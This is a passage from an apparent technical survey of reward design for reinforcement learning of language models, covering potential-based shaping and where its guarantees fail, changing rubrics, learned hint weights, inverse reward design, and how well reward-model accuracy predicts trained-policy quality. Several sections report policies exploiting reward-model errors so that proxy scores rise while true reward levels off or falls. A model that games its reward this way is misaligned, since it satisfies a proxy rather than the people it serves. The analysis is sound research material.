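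The gains on MATH are less than two points. Checking the final answer is already a good reward there, and the simple average makes the policy worse, probably because it rewards neat formatting as well as correct answers. The search mainly had to find how little weight to give the other signals.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training the writer was worthwhile. On GSM8K, they compared it with an untrained writer, which amounts to random search, and with GPT-4o, a much larger model that saw the previous round's formulas and scores. Each could test 56 formulas. The trained writer's best reward formula led to 79.2% correct answers, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o's best, 76.5% for random search and 75.8% for rewarding only correct answers. Over the seven rounds, the average for the trained writer's formulas rose from 75.1% to 78.3%, while the averages for the other two did not improve.

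On ALFWorld, the writer mostly learned to avoid bad formulas in the early rounds. In the first four rounds of one run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 because the writer stopped producing formulas that crashed or punished success. The best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898, which means little because the formula quoted above scored 0.859 in one round and 0.898 in another. Forty or more is a lot of training runs for telling working formulas from broken ones, but the final score is too noisy to rank the working ones precisely without many repeats.

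DERL-base needs between 40 and 128 training runs for the search, plus one for the final policy. On ALFWorld, the 128 search runs last 40 epochs each and the final run lasts 100, so the search takes as much training as about 50 final runs. DERL-full divides one normal run into rounds and tries eight formulas in each, which takes about as much training as eight full runs, plus the final one. With four formulas per round instead of eight, the search on GSM8K took half as much training and the final policy did equally well.

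### Checklists that change during training

For open-ended writing, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score each answer. As the policy improves, all its answers may get full marks on some criteria. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a criterion has no effect on training when every answer in the group gets the same score on it.

The covariance gradient gives the same result. If the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the gradient for a criterion's weight is the covariance between U and the scores on that criterion, divided by β. The gradient is zero when the scores are all equal, so a criterion can stop being useful for training even if people still care about it just as much.

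*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria while the policy trains. For each request, the policy writes eight video scripts. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that targets a remaining difference between the scripts, and another model scores them again. In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had asked for. The new criterion was whether the story explained its events. A script that presented its ghost as a fear of failure got no marks because this left the supernatural events unexplained.

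The replacements produced score differences in 78.2% of 3,336 cases. Policies trained with them scored 75.80 out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, compared with 71.98 for policies trained on fixed checklists and 63.66 before training. These figures are for criteria that penalise a flaw. Criteria that reward a desirable quality led to a lower score of 73.96.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and judged the final scripts, so the policies may partly have learned to produce what it scores highly. Tian and colleagues asked five doctoral students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority favoured the changing checklist in 38 pairs and the fixed one in 13. The students are a small and unusual audience for video scripts, but their choices make it unlikely that GPT-5.4's scoring habits explain the whole gain.

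Removing a criterion also removes the incentive to keep meeting it. In these experiments, later policies still mostly met the old requirements, but the final checklist for the ghost story omits the requirement that the script include what the user asked for.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the model that writes the checklists too. It earns reward for four things, with equal weight:

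- the spread of scores that its checklist gives to the policy's answers;
- the variety of its criteria;
- their similarity to a checklist prepared in advance;
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the prepared checklist, when the policy revises them using the new one.

The last of these comes closest to outcome training because it measures how the checklist affects the policy's answers, though it uses a quick revision instead of a training run. The spread of scores is a much weaker guide to a criterion's value. Scores on a criterion for British spelling could vary widely, but their covariance with U would be about zero if nobody cared about spelling.

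Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions from HealthBench and tested it on harder ones. With the full method, it earned 36.6% of the available marks, compared with 22.5% before training and 27.8% after training on the prepared checklists alone. They also tried a version with no prepared checklist, in which the new checklist itself measures the improvement from revision. This version earned 34.0% on HealthBench, but its result on a different set of medical questions fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%, and the share of instructions it followed completely on another test fell from 47.8% to 34.5%. Training on the prepared checklists alone, which stay fixed, caused losses about as large, while the full method improved both results. A changing checklist therefore doesn't by itself cause or prevent the damage. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only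 once.

They warn that a checklist writer and a policy built from the same model may reinforce each other's biases, and that the criteria may become too narrow. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list similar risks, including feedback loops and criteria whose meaning gradually changes. A designer could not detect either problem from rising scores if those scores were calculated from the changing checklist. Tian and colleagues could detect real progress because they kept the same twelve final measures throughout.

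## The case for keeping the preference record separate from the training signal

A designer who wants both a readable statement of what people want and a reward that trains well can keep the two separate. The preference record serves as the outer objective U, and the designer derives a training reward from it, which can change whenever training requires it. Singh and colleagues worked this way in Hungry-Thirsty. The designer's separate score showed that thirst didn't matter in itself, so nobody had to guess this from the learner's reward.

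In the strict version of this position, the designer adds only reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In the loose version, the training reward can be anything, and the designer uses the preference record to judge the resulting policy.

### Shaping that cancels out

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that potential-based shaping makes the strict version possible. If the potentials Φ(s) are bounded and γ is below 1, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the same policies optimal in any environment.

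The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a run visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel, as do all the later pairs. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return of every run that starts in s₀ falls by Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same.

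This is why a potential at M stopped the full planner from circling in the earlier two-planner example. With a potential of 2/0.99 (about 2.02) at M and 0 elsewhere, entering M earns a bonus of 2, so the one-step planner still goes there and finishes for 10 points. For the full planner, a round trip is worth 2 − 0.99 × 2.02 = 0, and going to M and finishing is worth 2 + 0.99 × (10 − 2.02) = 9.9, the same as without shaping.

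Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misreading of this result. Individual moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as the move to M does, but the learner can't raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. A bonus for good habits is one such change. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that controls when a language-model agent retrieves information, drafts, checks, revises or submits. They prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change which policy is best, and warn that it may encourage unnecessary checks. They therefore reward only the final result and use their counts of checks and revisions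 only for evaluation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a milestone bonus that the learner can collect only once may change which runs score best.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that the run never ends, or that the potential at the end doesn't matter. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can otherwise change which goal the learner prefers. For example, a learner might be able to end the task at one goal worth 0, with a potential of 1,000, or at another worth 100, with a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. This happens because the run stops at the goal, so no later step subtracts the potential the learner gained by reaching it.

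The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had earlier suggested, only shifts the problem to the states one move before the goals. A state where some runs stop and others continue can keep its usual potential in the runs that continue.

Another condition applies if the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma describes Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem, which requires the learner to enter and leave a state under the same version of the potential. Otherwise the two terms don't cancel.

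These conditions are easy to miss. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's score for progress towards a subgoal as the potential. This is attractive because a wrong score could slow learning but not change the best policy. The paper supports the claim with a test on three states in a row, where the learner earns 1 for reaching the last state and loses 0.1 each time it goes back to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy was the same under all four potentials tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the basic reward.

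The claim is too broad, however. When every state in the test had a potential of 1, the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.71 rather than to −0.10, because the last state kept its potential, which added 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the last state had a potential of −5, reaching it would be worth 0.9 − 4.05 = −3.15 and staying at the start forever would be worth −1, so the best policy would be to stay. These two values leave out the starting potential, which affects both equally.

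Their formula also breaks the second condition when the subgoal changes. Suppose a robot reaches a door, and the language model scores this state 1 for the subgoal "reach the door" but 0.2 for the next one, "open the door". The formula adds 1 to the robot's reward on arrival but subtracts only 0.2 when it leaves, so the robot keeps a bonus of about 0.8 for completing a subgoal that the language model chose. Using the new subgoal's score on arrival would fix this.

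### Why whole answers leave little to shape

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but usually receives one reward for the whole answer. Let the state be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and let γ be 1, since this kind of training usually has no discounting. The added terms then sum to

Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt).

If all finished answers have a potential of 0, shaping adds the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt. This can't change how the answers rank, and GRPO removes it altogether. If finished answers can have different potentials, shaping can change which answer is preferred. In this table, the prompt's potential is 1.

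| Answer | Original reward | Both final potentials 0 | Final potentials 0 for A and 2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the final potentials are free, the designer can turn any reward function for answers into any other, so calling a term "potential-based" guarantees nothing.

Even when the final potential is fixed, shaping can change how the reward is spread over the tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on the predicted length of the remaining text. Each token's credit then depends on whether it brings the end closer, but the shaping gives short answers no advantage in total reward.

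Whether this helps depends on the learner. Q-learning can benefit because shaping works like a change in the starting estimates, as Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, and good starting estimates can save a lot of time. For policy gradient methods, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that this kind of shaping doesn't change the average update. At each point in an answer, shaping subtracts the potential of the text so far from the return that follows. The amount subtracted is the same for every possible next token, so on average it doesn't push the policy toward any of them. The updates can become less noisy if the potential is a good estimate of the return still to come, or noisier if it isn't. The strict version is therefore safe for language models trained by policy gradient,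 but it can do little for them.

### MeRLa and its guarantee

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) claims that a method called MeRLa offers both safety and a large improvement. MeRLa adds 0.3 times a learned shaping score to an ordinary reward model's score. A small neural network calculates the shaping score from the prompt and the finished answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by GRPO, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%.

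Chu writes the shaping score as a sum of differences in potential between successive tokens and concludes that the score can't change the best policy. In the proof sketch, Chu argues that the sum depends only on the first and last states, and therefore not on the policy. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses, and the method doesn't fix that state's potential.

Chu also trains the shaping score to stay close to the potential-based form and reports a very small remaining error of 0.0034. This is not evidence of safety, because a designer can write any score for finished answers in that form by setting the potentials of all unfinished answers to 0 and choosing suitable potentials for the finished ones.

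Fixing the final potential would not be quite enough either, because the theorem allows any γ below 1 but the formula sums the token terms without discounting them. Suppose γ is 0.99, finished answers have a potential of 0, and unfinished answers have a potential of 1. An answer of 201 tokens then gets a shaping score 1 point lower than one of 101 tokens, so length affects the ranking.

The reported gains suggest that the shaping changes how answers rank or how far apart their scores are. If it added the same amount to every answer to a prompt, GRPO would subtract that amount and the policy would learn nothing from it. MeRLa may well be a better reward model than the one it starts from, but then it needs the same checks as any other reward model. Chu's claim that the shaping can't reduce performance in expectation rests on the same theorem, so it fails too.

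MeRLa fits a two-part reward to labels, so it isn't outcome training, although Chu describes it as a two-level problem with RLHF on the inner level. In the published algorithm, the designer trains the policy only after learning and freezing the shaping score. The algorithm learns that score by fitting the combined score to labelled pairs of answers from 64 auxiliary tasks, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus two terms that encourage varied scores and the potential-based form. A shaping score that was constant for each prompt would cancel out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the labels couldn't be used to train it.

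### Learning how far to trust a hint

The loose version allows the training reward to change which policy is best, and relies on the record to detect any harm. Gupta and colleagues built a method called BARFI for a designer who has a primary reward, which states the goal, and an auxiliary reward, which is a hint about how to reach it. The training reward is

f(s, a) + w₁(s) · primary reward + w₂(s) · auxiliary reward.

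BARFI learns the weights w₁ and w₂, which can differ from state to state, and the extra term f. It evaluates the trained policy by the primary reward alone, so it can set w₂ to zero if the hint does harm. BARFI also adjusts the learner's discount factor, with a penalty for high values. This favours training rewards that quickly show whether an action was good, since these work even for a short-sighted learner.

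BARFI uses the implicit gradient described earlier to calculate how the weights affect the finished policy. It approximates the inverse of the Hessian, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters.

In one test, a learner had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 100. An auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the centre square was meant to mark progress, but the learner could keep collecting it by going back there. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. Someone who saw only the training reward might conclude that the designer wanted the learner to avoid that square, but the primary reward still shows that the designer didn't care either way.

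Gupta and colleagues also tested BARFI on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar). Most of the hints rewarded actions that matched a known policy, either good or bad. The partly helpful hint for the car rewarded speed. Higher scores are better.

| Training reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly helpful hint |
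|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Primary plus auxiliary | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Difference in auxiliary reward | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simply adding a good hint works slightly better than BARFI on CartPole, but adding a bad one is disastrous. BARFI is therefore useful mainly to designers who don't know whether their hint is good or bad.

The bottom row shouldn't count against potential-based shaping, because the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, and these hints depend on the action. If every good action has a value of 1 and γ is 0.99, a good action followed by another earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so this formula penalises consistently good behaviour. For the same reason, it turned the bad hint into a useful one.

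### Charging for distance from the original reward

Instead of learning how much of a hint to use, a designer can start from the original reward and change it as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants to keep a learner away from certain actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff. The designer chooses a new reward R to minimise

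‖R − R₀‖ − λ · (the policy's performance under the original reward R₀).

Here ‖R − R₀‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes, and λ sets how much performance matters. Every policy within a margin ε of the best under R must avoid the forbidden actions. If several policies qualify, the designer uses the lowest performance among them.

The solution is simple when actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose there is only one state, where a forbidden action is worth 10 and the one permitted action is worth 6, and that ε is 1. The smallest change that works is to lower the forbidden action to 7.5 and raise the permitted one to 8.5, which is a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 from the original values. Lowering only the forbidden action, to 5, would be a distance of 5.

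In general, however, the problem is NP-hard, because the number of permitted policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Even guaranteeing a solution within a certain factor of the optimum is hard, where the factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a local search, which they tested on three small navigation tasks.

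Penalizing larger changes to the reward can lead to a worse policy. In one task, the goals were worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the goal worth 50 was forbidden. The search steered the learner to the goal worth 5 because steering it to the one worth 10 would have required larger changes to the reward. In another task, the search chose a less rewarding goal for a similar reason.

Banihashem and colleagues try to keep the changed rewards close to the originals because changing rewards may mean paying someone, or because an attacker may want to go unnoticed. For a designer with two functions, closeness is a poor guide to how badly someone would be misled by reading the training reward as the preference record. In the one-state example, a fairly small change reverses the order of the two actions, whereas potential-based shaping can change the rewards greatly without affecting which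 policy is best.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer may have written only one reward function and kept no separate record of preferences. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the learner should treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants. The paper builds on the optimal reward problem, but deals with a fallible designer rather than a limited learner. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the environment they had in mind, and may not have considered any other.

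Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that express the true aims, and M̃ the environment the designer had in mind. Each run ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and its true value is w*·φ(ξ). The likelihood of the written reward is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] ),

where the average is over the runs of a learner that follows w̃ in M̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 1, a reward that produces behaviour truly worth 5 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that produces behaviour worth 3. Combined with a prior, or a probability for each possible w* before reading the reward, this gives a probability for each w* afterwards.

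Suppose the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt. The written reward made it keep off the grass, so weights that penalise grass become more probable. No run in M̃ touched lava, so the likelihood is the same whatever the true weight for lava, and the written reward provides no evidence about that weight. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty for lava as evidence that lava is harmless.

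Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to reach its target on maps with 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design drew a sample of possible true rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step. They entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally.

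In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only sensor readings of 50 numbers each. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to such readings from the three safe types of terrain. All the methods did worse when the designer instead used a classifier that sorted every square into one of those three types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Planning for the worst case requires measuring the possible rewards from a common zero point, and the choice of zero is arbitrary, as it is for Bradley-Terry scores. If the zero is the value of one option, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under every reward in the sample. In early tests, the best zero was the value of average behaviour on the designer's map. This makes the robot prefer what is familiar, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs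 a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It has to solve many planning problems, which limited the tests to small grids.

Inverse reward design gives a designer a reason to store more than the reward function. The same weights mean something different if the designer tested them on lava, so the record should state where the designer expected them to apply. (If the designer distorted the reward to help a limited learner, working back to the preferences also requires a model of that learner.)

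### What the second function costs

A designer with two functions has to keep them consistent. If people change their minds about grass, the designer must update the record and, under the loose version, search for a new training reward, because the old one was chosen for the old aims. A potential-based term is easier to maintain because the designer can add it to the new record without changing which policy is best, although it may no longer speed up learning.

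The record can also be wrong, and keeping it separate doesn't correct its errors. In the earlier example, a fitted reward gave 10 to a rare, peculiar kind of answer that deserved 0. If that function is the record, a search over training rewards will favour whichever one produces such answers most often. Potential-based shaping will preserve the same bad optimum and may help the learner reach it sooner.

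Even when a second function contains the right information, a faulty preference record can cause that information to be lost. Suppose a designer who suspects a problem adds an auxiliary penalty for peculiar answers. BARFI scores the resulting policy against the faulty record, and because the penalty lowers that score, BARFI learns to give it no weight. The designer has to correct the record, which requires people to judge the current policy's answers.

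## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Designers usually choose between reward models by their ranking accuracy, because checking it takes far less computation than training a policy. If accuracy reliably predicted how good the trained policy would be, training reward models for the policies they produce would add little to training them to fit labels. Several groups have tested whether it does by training policies on many reward models and comparing the results.

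### What accuracy predicts

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them. DPO then trained each copy to prefer its reward model's top-scoring answer to another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the copies' answers. Of the measures tried, a reward model's accuracy in ranking answers by human preference predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the votes.

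With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to inflate the measured value. There were also clear exceptions. On tasks with checkable answers, the reward model InternLM2-20B picked the correct answer more often than the smaller InternLM2-7B (63% against 60%). But voters rated the policy trained with it lower, at 1,173, compared with 1,204 for the 7B model's policy and 1,178 for the original Llama model.

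*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. The paper compares benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

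The other use was training with PPO, a policy gradient method, on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised this to about 60, so accuracy was useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among the rest. Results were much worse when the reward model and policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. For this reason, some of the benchmark's top scorers hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise designers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

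*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy predicts results better for best-of-N sampling than for PPO, and that reward models of similar accuracy can train policies of very different quality. Razin and colleagues later proved part of the explanation. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so with a perfectly accurate reward model it always picks the best available answer, and no other reward model can do better. Policy gradient training also uses the distances between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

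Accuracy can also fail to predict policy quality because the candidate reward models are similarly accurate. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of just producing a number. Their accuracies on the HelpSteer3 benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies. A stricter score, which also checks the reasons the model gives for its verdict, had a correlation of 0.947. A model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as its length, is still scored as correct on accuracy but may mislead the policy into writing longer answers.

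### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Policy gradient training compares each answer's reward with the average, so the policy can learn little if all its likely answers have nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for the prompt. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have almost no reward variance.

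Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and very small steps. The time until the average true reward rises by a chosen amount is then at least

constant / V^(1/3),

where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the chosen amount, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's parameters affect its outputs. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that it makes the higher derivatives small too, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

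An example with three answers shows how this can happen.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Bunched scores | Spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | One in a million | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The bunched scores rank all three pairs correctly, but most of their range separates C from A and B, and the policy almost never gives C. The spread scores wrongly rank C above B. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, one gradient step of size 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 50.25% with the bunched scores and to 73% with the spread scores. Without a KL penalty, training with the bunched scores takes about 100 times as long as with the spread scores to bring A to any given probability. With a penalty of β = 0.05, even unlimited training with the bunched scores would bring A only to 60%, its probability under the best policy for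 those scores.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, as would GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. But in practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited sample of answers. If the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, which rescaling also amplifies. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

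They also prove that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there is a reward model at one level that trains a policy arbitrarily slowly and a reward model at the other that trains it much faster. In the extreme case, the slow reward model is perfectly accurate, while the fast one ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one very good answer far above all the others. The proof assumes a separate parameter for each answer, which real language models don't have. It doesn't imply that accurate reward models train policies poorly, since the slow model could equally be the less accurate of the two.

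To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Five were reward models trained on different proportions of comparisons from the policy's own answers and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth was ArmoRM with the gaps between answers' scores compressed but their order unchanged. The table shows four of these rewards and ArmoRM, all adjusted to the same scale.

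| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training on ArmoRM itself was slower than training on one of the fitted models. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on the fitted models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policies learned to exploit the models' errors.

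After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlations are largely due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Among the five fitted models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five alone which of the two matters. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

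Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a high score and every other answer the same low score, while a second reward model does the same for B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A.

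Razin and colleagues found the same in practice. They trained language models from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Neither the most accurate reward model nor the one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, was always the best. RM-Gemma-2B's own scores rose fastest for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

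### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at how individual scoring errors affect training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy keeps a number for each answer, called a logit, and the answer becomes more likely as its logit rises relative to the others. Policy gradient changes the logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

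Errors can therefore have three kinds of effect.

- **Harmful.** If a bad answer gets the highest score, the policy learns to give it. If it gets a middling score, the policy may spend a long time on it before finding something better.
- **Benign.** If an answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training generally makes the answer rarer. This does no harm unless the answer is one of the best. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never gives the answer.
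- **Beneficial.** If a mediocre answer is common, a score that is too low can stop the policy from settling on it.

The guarantee for rare answers holds only for a limited training time, and the probability it permits such an answer to have shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With features of length 1, each extra unit of time (roughly one gradient step of size 1) divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. Long training can therefore still lead a policy to a rare, overrated answer, as in the earlier example of peculiar answers that deserved 0 and got 10.

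To show how an error can help, Shang and colleagues simulated a prompt where the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for all others. Suppose the policy starts with the probabilities in the table, and there are so many bad answers that each one is very rare.

| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Starting probability | 0.100% | 10.0% | 89.9% |
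| After one step with the true rewards | 0.098% | 11.6% | 88.3% |
| After one step with the mediocre answer scored −1 | 0.1002% | 10.0% | 89.9% |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer and the best answer both score far above the policy's average of −0.82. But the mediocre answer is 100 times as common, so its logit rises about 90 times as fast, and the best answer becomes rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time, its average reward is about 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 above average, so the push towards it is ten times weaker than if the policy were still giving mostly bad answers.

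If the mediocre answer is scored −1, only the best answer is above average, and its probability rises from the first step. In the simulations, the policy went straight to the best answer with this error but stalled on the mediocre one with the true rewards. The delay grew as the best answer's starting probability fell. (Someone who read the scores as a preference record would wrongly conclude that people dislike the mediocre answer.)

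Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If the best answer starts with probability p, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most proportional to p^(−1) with the error. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, rising only about threefold when the best answer becomes a million times rarer.

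The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps, no KL penalty and a mediocre answer that starts out much more common than the best one. It also assumes that the answers have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly affect the others. This last assumption matters most for language models. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, rewarding the mediocre one also makes the best one more likely, and the policy may not get stuck. Punishing the mediocre answer would then push the policy away from the best one too.

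Shang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a real language model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. They compared a partial reward, which gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the partial reward in some cases taught the model only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In other such cases, only the partial reward worked. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Partial credit can therefore hold a policy back, but a designer can't predict when it will just from how likely the model is to follow each instruction at the start.

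### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

If some errors do no harm, a measure that ignores them should better predict how good the trained policy is. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 2 and a reward model gives 1 to the preferred answer and 1.5 to the rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this as an error, because training will tend to make both answers rarer. But the measure can miss harmful errors, since it also ignores a wrong ranking when the preferred answer is excellent and should have scored above average.

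They tested harm-aware accuracy on 13 reward models and four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, running each combination three times with ArmoRM as the ground truth. It usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. The results were similar with other prompts, with another ground truth, and with a GPT model as the judge.

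Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so no single result here is strong evidence. The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that it usually had the higher correlation across many settings. A version that gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce was not consistently better, which suggests that errors on improbable answers were not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicted so poorly.

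### Judges that reason

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. A reasoning judge generates written reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, while an answer-only judge outputs only its choice. Both were trained on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the reference judge's choices more often than the answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

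Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. A policy repeatedly wrote pairs of stories, a judge picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. The policies' Elo ratings came from the reference judge's comparisons of stories from different policies and stages of training. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

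| Policy size | Judge size | Advantage of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
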